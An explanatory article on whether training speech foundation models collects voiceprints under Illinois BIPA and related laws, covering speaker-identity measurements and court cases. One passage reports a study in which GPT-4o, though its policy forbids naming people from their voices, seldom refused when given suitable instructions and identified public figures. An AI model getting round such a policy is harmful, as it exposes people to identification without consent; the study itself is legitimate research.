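# Biometric privacy law and the training of speech foundation models

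## Speech models and the laws that cover voices

Biometric privacy law governs data that can identify a person by their body or behaviour, including fingerprints, scans of the face or iris and, in several jurisdictions, measurements of the voice. Speech foundation models are large machine-learning models that developers train on many hours of speech and then adapt to tasks such as speech recognition (turning speech into text), speech synthesis (generating speech, usually from text) and spoken conversation. Many of the people recorded have had no dealings with the developer. The law is unsettled on whether training on their recordings amounts to taking a biometric identifier from them. In May 2026 a group of Illinois journalists and audiobook narrators raised the question in lawsuits against Google and eight other companies, as Biometric Update reported in *Tech giants sued under BIPA over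 voiceprints used to train AI*.

### Building a speech model

Speech models are called "foundation" models because they can be reused. The thesis *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) describes a generic model that is trained on large-scale data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. These tasks include identifying speakers, recognizing emotion, and transcribing and synthesizing speech. Developing such a model has four stages: gathering recordings, pretraining, adaptation and release.

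Developers collect much of their training audio from the internet. The electronics maker Xiaomi trained the model in *MiMo-Audio* (2025) on public podcasts, audiobooks, news broadcasts, interviews and conference recordings. Its automated pipeline evens out the audio, finds the speech, splits it by speaker (diarization), transcribes it and grades its quality. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) started with about nine million hours of internet audio and kept roughly four million after removing non-speech. Some developers also pay for recordings. For *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a Meta transcription system covering more than 1,600 languages, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues worked with local organizations that recruited and paid native speakers. The dataset they released covers over 300 languages at an average of ten hours each, or a little over 3,000 hours in total, which is a tiny fraction of what pretraining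 uses.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The most common method uses unlabeled recordings. The software hides part of the sound, the model predicts it from the surrounding sound, and the software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it learns and later uses to produce output) to improve later predictions. Other models learn from audio paired with transcripts. Newer models that generate speech tend to work more like text chatbots. A neural codec compresses each short stretch of sound into acoustic tokens, which are codes from a fixed set, and the model learns to predict the next tokens. After training, the model runs on its weights and no longer needs the recordings.

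The amount of speech used to train these models has grown very quickly. The larger version of wav2vec 2.0, an influential model from 2020, was trained on 60,000 hours. *ConvexLLM* (2026) reports that OpenAI pretrained its transcription model Whisper-large-v3 on five million hours, four million of them with machine-made labels, and gives a figure of about 13 million hours for Kimi-Audio, a newer model. Alibaba's Qwen team reports over five million hours in ten languages in its *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026). Xiaomi reports more than 100 million hours. Its token counts are consistent with that figure, since 2.4 trillion units of audio at 6.25 per second come to about 107 million hours, although a recording used twice would count twice. Developers sort this much audio by machine and may not know who most of the speakers are.

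Adaptation uses less data than pretraining, and the data is chosen more carefully. Google DeepMind (2024) pretrained a dialogue model on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, then tuned it on a much smaller set of high-quality conversations. The Qwen team tuned its model on listeners' preferences and, in a last step, on particular voices. A developer can also adapt someone else's model. *ConvexLLM* started with a part of Whisper that OpenAI had pretrained and added at most 271,000 hours of its own audio. The company that gathered the recordings may therefore not be the one that sells the product, which makes it harder to say who "collected" the data.

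A company usually releases a speech model either by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access, or by publishing them for anyone to download. The Qwen team published its model's weights under a permissive open-source licence, and the model can clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

### Recordings, transcripts, measurements and profiles

A developer who trains a speech model on a podcast interview posted online may handle the speaker's voice in several forms, and the laws treat those forms differently.

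Illinois's definition of a biometric identifier expressly excludes photographs but does not mention sound recordings. The US Federal Trade Commission counts a recording of someone's voice as biometric information in itself. In the European Union, a recording of an identifiable speaker is personal data, but it becomes biometric data only through what the law calls "specific technical processing".

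A transcript records a speaker's words without the sound of the voice, so the biometric definitions hardly apply to it. It can still be sensitive. Nautsch, Jasserand and colleagues (2019), in *The GDPR & Speech Data*, a paper by lawyers and speech engineers, point out that software could predict a speaker's political opinions or religious beliefs from the words alone, and European law gives special protection to data that reveals such things.

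Most of the legal difficulty concerns measurements of the voice, which are numbers that software computes from the sound. They range from simple ones such as pitch to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for recordings of the same person. Acoustic tokens are also measurements of the voice, although engineers design them to rebuild the sound and not to identify the speaker.

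A stored voice profile is a measurement that a company keeps and ties to a person or an account, as a bank does when it lets customers log in by speaking. Companies also make profiles for voice cloning, which is a less familiar use. Google's Chirp 3 service turns as little as ten seconds of speech into a "voice cloning key", according to Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), which the Chicago law firm filed against Google for the Illinois plaintiffs. The plaintiffs argue that such a key is a voiceprint in any ordinary sense of the word, even though it is used to imitate the speaker. A pretraining run, by contrast, may involve millions of recordings, transcripts and measurements without producing a profile of any named person.

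### The main laws

**Illinois.** The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, lists retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of hand or face geometry as biometric identifiers. It does not define "voiceprint", so courts have had to work out a test. Its main rule is that before a private entity collects, buys or otherwise obtains an identifier, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release, meaning informed written consent, which can be signed electronically. The act also requires a public schedule for destroying the data, forbids selling or profiting from it, restricts disclosure and demands reasonable security. Any person "aggrieved" by a violation can sue a company or an individual, but not a state or local agency, and the act exempts financial institutions that a federal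 privacy statute already covers. A successful claimant recovers $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The fixed sums are called statutory damages, and a claimant can recover them without proving a loss.

**Texas.** Section 503.001 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, in force since 2009, has almost the same list of identifiers. Its consent rule is narrower. Any person or company must inform people and get their consent before capturing an identifier "for a commercial purpose", but neither the notice nor the consent has to be in writing. The section exempts voiceprint data that financial institutions retain. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. Since January 2026 the section has also exempted the development and training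 of AI systems, unless someone uses or deploys a system to identify a specific individual.

**European Union.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to organizations in the EU and to many outside it that serve or monitor people there. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as data that results from technical processing of a person's bodily or behavioural traits and can "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Article 9 forbids processing such data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Data covered by this ban is called special category data. National data protection authorities can investigate and fine organizations, and individuals can complain to the authorities or sue for compensation.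 Where Article 9 does not apply, the GDPR's ordinary rules still do, because they cover all personal data, including plain recordings.

**US federal enforcement.** The United States has no general federal biometric statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices whatever type of data is involved. Only the FTC can bring a Section 5 case. In 2023 its commissioners voted 3–0 to adopt the *Policy Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Biometric Information*, which covers voice recordings, as well as data derived from them that could reasonably be used to identify the speaker. The statement binds neither the public nor the agency, which must still prove a breach of existing law in each case. The Supreme Court closed one of the FTC's main routes to money awards in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*.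 Under the Biden administration, the agency signalled that it would rely more on other penalties, including orders to destroy models built on unlawfully obtained data. Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) calls it unclear whether the present leadership will do the same. The agency has been withdrawing older guidance, including a statement on health apps that MLex's *US FTC withdraws Health Breach Notification Rule policy statement* (2026) reported in September. By early December 2026 there was no sign that it had withdrawn the biometric statement.

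### Laws about recognition, models that transcribe and speak

Most of this law was written with machines that recognize people in mind. BIPA's findings mention finger-scan payments at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. Legislators worried about identity theft, because a person can replace a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint. Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the processing of biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person. Transcribing a podcast does not require the speaker's name, so the developer of a transcription model can argue with some force that the model is not being used to identify anyone.

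The plaintiffs in the Google case answer that what matters is the nature of the data. Their complaint calls a voiceprint a "mathematical capture of the acoustic features" of a voice, such as pitch, timbre and resonance, and alleges that training extracts those features and stores them in the model's weights. But the same passage adds that a voiceprint identifies the individual. So even under the plaintiffs' definition, their case depends largely on whether the numbers inside a speech model can distinguish one speaker from others, which is partly a technical question.

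Each side can find support in how speech models are designed. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* explains that some pretraining methods aim to keep the spoken content while ignoring who is speaking. Xiaomi instead designed MiMo-Audio so that all the information in the speech signal would pass through the model. MiMo-Audio can transcribe a recording, continue it in the same speaker's voice, or convert one person's speech into another's voice, though its training data did not include voice conversion. The Qwen team trained a speaker encoder alongside its main model for "precise identity control". The same model may therefore both transcribe speech and imitate voices, so a developer's stated purpose is weak evidence of what the model has learned about voices.

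Lawmakers and regulators have not settled on which uses of voice data the law should cover. In Texas, coverage now depends on what the finished system does. The FTC's statement covers technologies that use biometric information "for any purpose", including purposes other than recognition. BIPA has no exemption for training and does not address it, because nobody was training speech models on this scale when Illinois passed the law in 2008. Illinois judges will have to decide whether the law covers training.

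### How a US class action runs

Those judges will mostly face the question in class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Plaintiffs sue this way because one person's $1,000 would not pay for a lawsuit against a large company, while a class of 100,000 people at $1,000 each has $100 million at stake.

The case opens with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiffs' allegations but does not prove them. When plaintiffs believe something but lack direct evidence, they plead it "on information and belief". The Google plaintiffs do this when they allege that Google applied the methods in its published research to the recordings used to train its commercial voice models. BIPA claimants can sue in state court, or in federal court if it has jurisdiction. The Google plaintiffs chose federal court under the Class Action Fairness Act, which lets federal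 courts hear class actions with at least 100 members, more than $5 million in dispute, and at least one class member who is a citizen of a different state from a defendant.

The company usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, which argues that even if every factual allegation were true, the law would not entitle the plaintiffs to any relief. If the judge denies the motion, the claim is legally possible and the case continues, but the judge has not found that the company did anything wrong. If the judge grants it, the plaintiffs often get a chance to rewrite the complaint.

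The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and its witnesses answer questions under oath. Discovery matters more than usual in training cases. The plaintiffs suing Google allege that the company has never disclosed where its pretraining speech came from, and discovery may be their first chance to find out whether it included their recordings.

At class certification, the judge decides whether the named plaintiffs may represent the rest of the class. The class must have many members, and the questions they share must outweigh the individual ones. Identifying which Illinois residents speak somewhere in millions of hours of unlabelled audio could be a serious obstacle to certification. Either side may ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial, which is available only when no material fact is in dispute. Any remaining claims go to trial, and the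 loser can appeal.

The parties can settle at almost any point. In a class action, members of the certified class must get notice and a chance to object, and the judge must then approve the terms as fair. The company normally pays the members but admits no wrongdoing. A settlement sets no precedent, so the legal question remains unresolved.

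## How speech models represent who is speaking

Engineers can measure how well a set of numbers distinguishes one speaker from another, and they have done so at almost every stage of a speech model, from the raw sound to the finished model's answers. These measurements don't settle what legally counts as a voiceprint, which judges will decide.

### From sound to speaker embedding

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 per second in speech research. Software cuts the list into short overlapping frames and measures each frame's energy in each frequency band. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (Li, Cheng and Li, 2025) uses a common setup in which each frame lasts 25 milliseconds, a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, and each yields 80 numbers, so one second of speech becomes about 8,000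 numbers. These numbers, called spectral features, reflect the words, the speaker, the room and the microphone all at once.

In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a recording that identify the speaker. They separated recordings into pitch and spectral envelope, the broad shape that a person's throat and mouth give to the sound, and rebuilt speech with one person's pitch and another's envelope. As measured by one speaker-matching system, speech that kept only a speaker's envelope retained 79% of the similarity between unaltered recordings, while speech that kept only the pitch retained 26%. With a second system the gap was much smaller, 92% against 82%. The Google plaintiffs name pitch, timbre and resonance as parts of a voiceprint, and on this evidence resonance distinguishes people better than pitch does.

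An embedding system reduces the features of a whole clip to one short list of numbers, called the speaker embedding. Engineers first train a neural network to identify the speaker of each clip in a collection covering thousands of people. They then remove the part that names the speaker and use the numbers that fed into it as the embedding, which has 256 numbers in Li and colleagues' system. A network that can tell thousands of people apart can usually also tell apart people who weren't in the training data, so engineers can compute useful embeddings for them too. The x-vector system established this method in 2018. ECAPA-TDNN refined it in 2020 and is still commonly used for comparison.

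### Comparing two recordings

To compare two recordings, software usually computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

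Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 256. A bank has stored (2, 1, 2) for a customer, and a caller's embedding is (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each embedding has a vector length of 3, so the score is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. A second caller, with (2, −2, 1), scores (4 − 2 + 2)/9, or 0.44. With a threshold of 0.6, the bank accepts the first caller and rejects the second. It would reject both at 0.9 and accept both at 0.4.

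A bank that raises its threshold for accepting a voice match gets fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally common. Bonastre, Delgado and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics*, call it a compact measure of how well a system tells voices apart, but concede that it gives an incomplete picture and that international standards have deprecated it. Almost every paper still reports it.

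Equal error rates in speaker verification have fallen a great deal. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 8.8% for i-vectors, the leading method before neural networks, on a standard test made from YouTube interviews with celebrities. ECAPA-TDNN lowered the rate to 0.87%. Li and colleagues reached 0.12%, or about one error in 800 comparisons.

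Error rates are higher on other recordings. The lowest rate that Li and colleagues achieved on a set of Chinese celebrity recordings was 4.67%. *FineSpeaker* (2026) reports that an established system's error rate on the same collection rose from 7.5% on full clips to 23.1% on half-second ones. Phone lines and audio compression also raise error rates, although developers can train systems to handle them. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) cut the error rate across 26 kinds of degradation from 7.2% to 2.0%, partly by adding artificially degraded audio and more speakers to the training data.

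Acted speech is particularly difficult for speaker-recognition models. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) cites an experiment with ten Japanese voice actresses in which ECAPA-TDNN's error rate was 2.6% when both clips were in the same acting style and 25.1% when the styles differed. Some of the Illinois plaintiffs narrate audiobooks, and this kind of software may classify a narrator who performs several characters as several people.

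An average can hide differences between speakers. A system with a mediocre equal error rate may still recognize a few people with near certainty. *The Privacy ZEBRA* (Nautsch, Patino and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed measuring the worst case for an individual as well as the average for a population.

### Finding one voice among thousands

A bank checks a caller against one customer, but identifying an unknown speaker means comparing the recording with everyone on a list, and each comparison could produce a false match. At a false-match rate of 1%, searching a list of 1,000 people that doesn't include the speaker will return ten false matches on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of returning none is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Keeping the chance of any false match down to 1% would require a rate of about 0.001% per comparison, and a threshold strict enough for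 that would also miss more true matches.

In experiments, speaker recognition systems make more errors as the list of people they search grows. In *VoxWatch*, Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero (2023) set the threshold so that a system missed 5% of the people on a watchlist. When the list grew from 50 names to 500, the share of outsiders wrongly matched to someone on it rose from 2.4% to 16.1%. In *VoxBlink2*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested a system with an equal error rate of only 1.02% on the celebrity test. They allowed false alarms for 1% of outsiders and gave the system one clip of each person on the list. It correctly named 93% of known speakers from a list of 60, 83% from 600 and 66% from 6,000. With five clips per person, the figure for 6,000 rose to 87%.

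Identification accuracy depends on who is on the list of candidate speakers as well as how long the list is. In *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026), one system's identification rate ranged from 76% to 92% across different lists of 75 people. Kato compared recordings of 1,168 professional voice actors, whose trained voices tend to resemble one another. The best combination of systems named the wrong actor for about 2.6% of clips, but the error was 13.0% when the clips being compared came from different recording sessions.

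All of these lists are far smaller than a pretraining collection. A million hours of speech contains 900 million four-second clips. If a plaintiff searched them for their own voice at a false-match rate of 0.001%, they would get about 9,000 false matches mixed in with any true ones.

### Speaker identity in hidden layers

Unlike embedding systems, most speech foundation models are not built to recognize people. A foundation model passes each clip through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. To test whether a layer's output still contains information about the speaker, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on that output while leaving the model unchanged. If the probe can identify the speakers, the information is easy to extract from that layer.

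Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) made the largest recent comparison in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*. For 11 models pretrained on unlabelled audio, they averaged each layer's output over each clip and trained a probe on 212,400 clips to identify the speaker among 1,327 people. On about 23,600 other clips, the probe was right 77% of the time with the best layer of the weakest model and 98.7% of the time with the best layer of the strongest, WavLM-Large. Five embedding systems built to recognise speakers scored between 98.0% and 98.4% on the same clips.

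That result calls for some caution. The researchers split the data by clip, so the probe had already trained on other clips of the same people and may have learned to recognize a microphone or a room along with the voice. WavLM's developers had also pretrained it to handle noisy and overlapping speech, which probably makes a model more likely to distinguish speakers.

Li and colleagues ran a stricter test, because their system had to compare speakers who were not in its training data. They used w2v-BERT 2.0, a model of roughly 600 million parameters that its developers had pretrained on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled speech. They kept those parameters fixed and used celebrity clips labelled by speaker to train only a small add-on of 6.2 million parameters. The system's equal error rate was 0.43%, half that of ECAPA-TDNN. They later reached the 0.12% by also adjusting the base model and using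 more data. The base model's layers must already have held nearly all the information needed to tell unfamiliar speakers apart.

The evidence so far is that transcription models retain much of the information about who is speaking, even though their training rewards only the right words. Zhou and colleagues probed a small version of Whisper with recordings of 20 Mandarin speakers. The probe identified the right speaker 97.5% of the time from the third layer and 92.0% from the sixth and last. Distinguishing 20 people is an easy test, but guessing would succeed only 5% of the time.

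In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Transformer Layers in Wav2Vec 2.0, XLS-R, and Whisper*, Stuhlmann and Saxer (2025) tested whether clips of the same person formed clusters, using 50 speakers. In wav2vec 2.0 and its multilingual relative XLS-R, the clusters were clear in the early layers but had merged by the last one. In Whisper, they were still recognizable in the final layer. Information about who is speaking can remain even after the clusters fade. In the 20-speaker test, a trained probe could still identify 95% of speakers from wav2vec 2.0's final layer.

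Whisper's layers also hold information about groups of speakers. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that a probe could identify a speaker's accent from one layer of Whisper-large-v3 with 97% accuracy. The sound of the voice disappears only at the output, where the model turns its numbers into text. Alibaba built its Qwen2-Audio model on Whisper-large-v3's encoder, the part that processes the sound. A company that adapts a transcription model can therefore acquire a good deal of information about speakers without seeking it.

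### Acoustic tokens

Most models that generate speech represent the sound of a voice as acoustic tokens from a neural codec. Many codecs, including Google's SoundStream (2021), encode each stretch of sound in rounds. The first code approximates the sound, and each later code describes what the earlier ones missed. Google's AudioLM (2022) combined SoundStream's tokens with a second set, taken from the hidden layers of a pretrained model, that mainly carries the content of the speech. Given a few seconds of speech from a person who was not in its training data, AudioLM could continue in the same voice, so the tokens from those seconds must have described the voice well enough to imitate it.

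It is harder to say how much tokens alone, without that machinery, reveal about who is speaking. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on how often each code occurred in a clip, ignoring the order, again with a small set of speakers. For EnCodec, a codec of the same general design as SoundStream, the classifier correctly identified 53.5% of speakers from the first round of codes and 67.0% from all eight rounds. For tokens made from the hidden layers of HuBERT, a model pretrained on unlabelled audio, accuracy ranged from 38% to 96%, depending on the layer and the number of different codes allowed, with larger sets of codes preserving more information about the speaker.

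These figures probably understate how much speaker information codec tokens contain, because counting codes discards their order, which the codec needs to rebuild the sound. Anyone with the tokens and the codec can reconstruct the audio and run an ordinary speaker-matching system on it. Zhou and colleagues warn that their comparison is not a final ranking of codecs, and advise developers to check for speaker information in the tokens they use.

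### Asking audio language models who is speaking

Audio language models are chatbots that take in sound without a separate transcription step. Researchers have tested whether these models can recognize people when asked, which is different from testing what a probe can extract.

The models do badly at judging whether two clips have the same speaker. Thebaud and colleagues asked six of them, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini, how likely it was that two celebrity clips came from the same person. GPT-4o did best, with an equal error rate of 22.6%. Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 45%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o, Qwen and the two Gemini models identified the speaker's gender correctly in 91% to 98% of cases. The models seem to have relied on clues such as gender to compare clips, because GPT-4o's error rate rose to 39% in a test where both speakers always had the same gender.

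A little extra training can make an audio language model much better at telling whether two clips come from the same speaker. In *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that three open models were right between about half and three-quarters of the time, where chance is half. They then added 18 million parameters to one of the models, Kimi-Audio, and trained those parameters on nine million pairs of clips. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 95% on pairs of celebrity clips in which different speakers were always the same gender. On clips shorter than two seconds, it scored 80.9%, compared with 78.8% for ECAPA-TDNN, a dedicated speaker-recognition model. A model's poor answers are therefore weak evidence that its layers lack information about the speaker's identity.

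*The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could name public figures from the sound of their voices. It used clips of 12 people from videos published after the model's training data ended, and excluded every clip that the model could attribute from the transcript alone. OpenAI's policy forbids such identification, but with suitable instructions the model seldom refused. Leaving refusals aside, it correctly named Donald Trump every time, Kamala Harris 72% of the time, the mathematics video maker Grant Sanderson 70% of the time and the poet Ocean Vuong 11.5% of the time. Sanderson's result is better evidence of voice recognition than Trump's, because a model that answered "Donald Trump" whenever it was unsure would also do well on Trump's clips. All 12 were well-known people with many recordings online, so the experiment does not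 show that the model could name a private person whose podcast was in the training data.

The models can also guess at personal traits. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) tested 13 models on more than 22,000 clips, asking about eight traits, including age, health and income. Nine open models averaged 93% accuracy on gender. The evidence that models can infer subtler traits comes from a few high scores. Qwen3-Omni-Flash chose the right income category for 61% of clips and the right education category for 58%, but scored only 8% on social class. The nine open models averaged 26% on income and 15% on education. Refusal rates also varied widely. GPT-4o declined every question about weight, while most of the open models hardly ever refused.

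Developers have since released more capable models than the ones in these tests, so the scores are best read as a minimum. However, *Omnilingual-MsASR* (October 2026) describes a substantial gap between understanding what someone said and identifying who said it.

### Which representations can identify a person

Only the speaker embedding can be used for identification without further processing. Identifying someone still requires comparing the embedding with one from a known person, and the result becomes less reliable as the number of candidates grows.

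Spectral features, hidden layers and acoustic tokens need one more step than speaker embeddings before they can be used to identify a speaker. An engineer can feed the features into an existing embedding system, train a small add-on for the hidden layers, or turn codec tokens back into sound. A company that can train a speech model could easily do any of these, even if it never does, and both Li and colleagues and Borodin and colleagues have published their systems for anyone to use.

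A transcript discards the voice, though the words may still identify the speaker. Accent or gender narrows the set of possible speakers but does not identify one. Speech tokens drawn from a small set of codes lose much of the information about the speaker, but speaker identification from even the least revealing HuBERT tokens was several times better than guessing.

Nearly all of these measurements are of numbers that a model computes while processing a particular clip, and software can delete those numbers a moment later. Of these experiments, only GPT-4o's naming of public figures gives direct evidence about the weights, which remain after training. The model had no reference recording to compare with, so it must have drawn the names from what it had learned.

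## When voice data counts as a voiceprint in Illinois

BIPA applies to a speech developer only if the company obtains or keeps a "biometric identifier" or "biometric information". *740 ILCS 14/10* defines both terms. It lists voiceprints as biometric identifiers, along with fingerprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. It excludes handwriting samples, physical descriptions and information captured from a patient in a health care setting, among other things. A company that transcribes medical appointments may therefore have no obligations under the act for the patients' voices.

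Biometric information is information "based on an individual's biometric identifier used to identify an individual", however a company converts or stores it. Because biometric information requires a biometric identifier, the definitions of both terms depend, for voice data, on the word "voiceprint", which the General Assembly did not define.

The phrase "used to identify" appears in the definition of biometric information but not in that of a biometric identifier. A plaintiff can infer that a voiceprint counts as an identifier even if the company never uses it to identify anyone. McDonald's (2023) argued the opposite in a court brief defending its drive-through voice assistant. It said that the word "identifier" already includes the requirement, and that everything else on the list of identifiers, from fingerprints to iris scans, is a way of identifying people.

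### Readings of an undefined word

In 2017 the Illinois Attorney General's office had to decide whether a recorded 911 call is a biometric identifier. A reporter had asked the Will County sheriff for two calls made from the home of a missing child. The sheriff refused, partly because the state's public records law lets agencies withhold biometric identifiers. That law doesn't define the term, and the office reads it together with BIPA's list, so its decision also matters for BIPA.

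In *Public Access Opinion 17-011* (2017), the Illinois Attorney General's office ordered a sheriff to release recordings of 9-1-1 calls. According to the Illinois Association of School Boards' summary, *Disclosure of 9-1-1 Call Recordings* (2017), the office reasoned that a biometric identifier involves measuring and analyzing a unique characteristic that identifies a person, and that these recordings contained no measurement of anyone's voice. The opinion binds only the parties. Its reasoning is much more useful to a company that merely stores audio than to a speech developer, because speech models begin by measuring the sound.

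Illinois courts often consult a dictionary when a statute leaves a word undefined. The 2019 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, which McDonald's quoted, describes a voiceprint as a "distinctive pattern of curved lines and whorls" that a machine makes by measuring speech "for the purpose of identifying an individual speaker". The lines and whorls resemble the paper charts that voice examiners once compared by eye. Modern speaker-recognition software produces lists of numbers, so a literal reading would exclude even the voice profile that a bank uses to verify callers. The words about purpose are more useful to defendants, since a company that measures speech only to transcribe it is not doing so to identify the speaker.

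*Rivera v. Google*, a 2017 decision by a federal judge in Chicago, concerned face templates that Google allegedly made from people's photographs. In a passage that McDonald's quoted, the judge called a biometric identifier "a set of measurements of a specified physical component" that is "used to identify a person". The judge also remarked that someone who records a voice "without generating a voiceprint" does not violate the act. Defendants rely on the words "used to identify", but those words may only describe a kind of measurement, in which case a voiceprint could qualify even if the defendant never used it to identify anyone.

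In *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services*, a federal judge in Delaware likewise wrote in 2023 that audio alone is not a biometric identifier. The plaintiffs had phoned the financial company John Hancock and alleged that Amazon's call-center service used another firm's technology to make voiceprints of them. The district court later ruled for Amazon at summary judgment.

Under all of these readings, a voiceprint requires some measurement of the voice. They leave room for dispute about whether the company's purpose in measuring must be to identify someone, or whether it is enough that the measurement could be used to do so.

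### The drive-through assistant

Shannon Carpenter ordered food from an automated voice assistant at a McDonald's in Lombard, Illinois, and sued in 2021. He alleged that the assistant had collected his voiceprint without his consent, and he cited a patent on the technology.

McDonald's asked the court to dismiss the case. In January 2022 Judge John Robert Blakey dismissed a disclosure claim but let the consent claim continue. According to the compliance vendor Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, he considered pitch, volume, accent and similar traits individually too general to identify a person uniquely. But Carpenter had also alleged that the assistant took mechanical measurements of customers' voices and that McDonald's combined the results with other information to recognize repeat customers.

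Two years later, the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted Blakey's reasoning in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Blakey had thought it reasonable to infer, "though far from proven", that the assistant had collected a voiceprint. He also held that BIPA can apply even if the voiceprint "merely could be used to identify a plaintiff", so McDonald's could lose even if it had never tried to recognize anyone.

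By April 2023 the parties had exchanged evidence, and McDonald's asked for summary judgment. Its brief is one side's argument, but it describes an ordinary speech-recognition system in unusual detail. The assistant converts speech into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and matches them to menu items. To do so it computes mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact form of the spectral features that most speech software starts from. McDonald's reported that experts on both sides regarded MFCCs as simply a mathematical representation of information in the voice signal, and that Carpenter's expert had concluded that the assistant "did not perform speaker recognition".

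McDonald's argued that the assistant could not have identified Carpenter even if the company had wanted it to. Identification would require software designed for the job, a model of the known speaker's voice and a long enough run of MFCCs, and the assistant lacked at least one of these. The software is probably the easiest to get. The assistant used Kaldi, a free speech-recognition toolkit that researchers also used to build the x-vector speaker-recognition system. A sample that McDonald's knew to be Carpenter's voice would have been harder to get.

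Carpenter tried to fill that gap by asking McDonald's for sales data, payment tokens, the account numbers of people who used its app, and the names and zip codes that some of them had provided. McDonald's replied that none of this, alone or combined, could connect a person with voice data from the assistant.

McDonald's also argued that it had not "captured" any MFCCs, because the assistant did not keep them. An Illinois appeals court had defined "capture" in *Barnett v. Apple* (2022) as recording something in a permanent file. The Illinois Supreme Court used a broader dictionary definition, "to take, seize, or catch", in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023). Under that definition, software that computes a measurement and deletes it a moment later has arguably still captured it. This matters a lot to speech developers, because most of the measurements in a training run are just as short-lived.

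### Face signatures that could not identify

The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered the same capability rule in 2024 in *Zellmer v. Meta*, a case about faces. Clayton Zellmer did not use Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook computed lists of numbers called face signatures from those photographs. It compared such signatures with stored templates of its users' faces to suggest whom to tag.

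The appeals court ruled for Meta. *Order Re: Discovery Dispute* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, says the judges found no real dispute that, on the evidence, face signatures could not identify a person. The signatures were therefore neither biometric identifiers nor biometric information. The judges also found "particularly persuasive" an Illinois federal ruling, *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), which had recognized that BIPA applies to a company that could identify people from face scans even if it doesn't. It would therefore not have been enough for Meta to show that it had never used the signatures to identify Zellmer.

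A face signature is similar to a speaker embedding in that neither leads to a name without a known sample for comparison. Facebook had no template for Zellmer, who had no account. If that is why his signatures could not identify him, the same kind of numbers might be an identifier for a Facebook user but not for a non-user. If the reason was something in the numbers themselves, *Zellmer* is much less relevant to speaker embeddings, which engineers design for matching people.

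The decision binds federal courts in California, where several large technology companies have their headquarters. Judges in Illinois can choose whether to follow it, and the Illinois Supreme Court has final authority over what the statute means.

### Delgado v. Meta

The fullest test so far of how the rule applies to voices is a case in San Francisco. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois Facebook user, had dictated messages, sent audio clips and made calls through Meta's Messenger app. In August 2023 she sued Meta, alleging that it had taken her voiceprint without the notice and consent that BIPA requires. Meta answered that she had alleged only a recording of her voice.

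Judge Susan Illston let the main claims go forward in February 2024. Delgado had cited a patent on recognizing users by voiceprint, which Facebook applied for in 2016 and obtained in 2020. She also cited Meta's US privacy notice, which since January 2023 had mentioned "voice recordings which may be used to identify you". Meta objected that owning a patent does not prove that a company uses the invention, and that it had written the notice to comply with a California law on recordings. Illston left both objections for later. Because Delgado had alleged more than a recording, Illston did not have to decide whether a recording alone could be a voiceprint.

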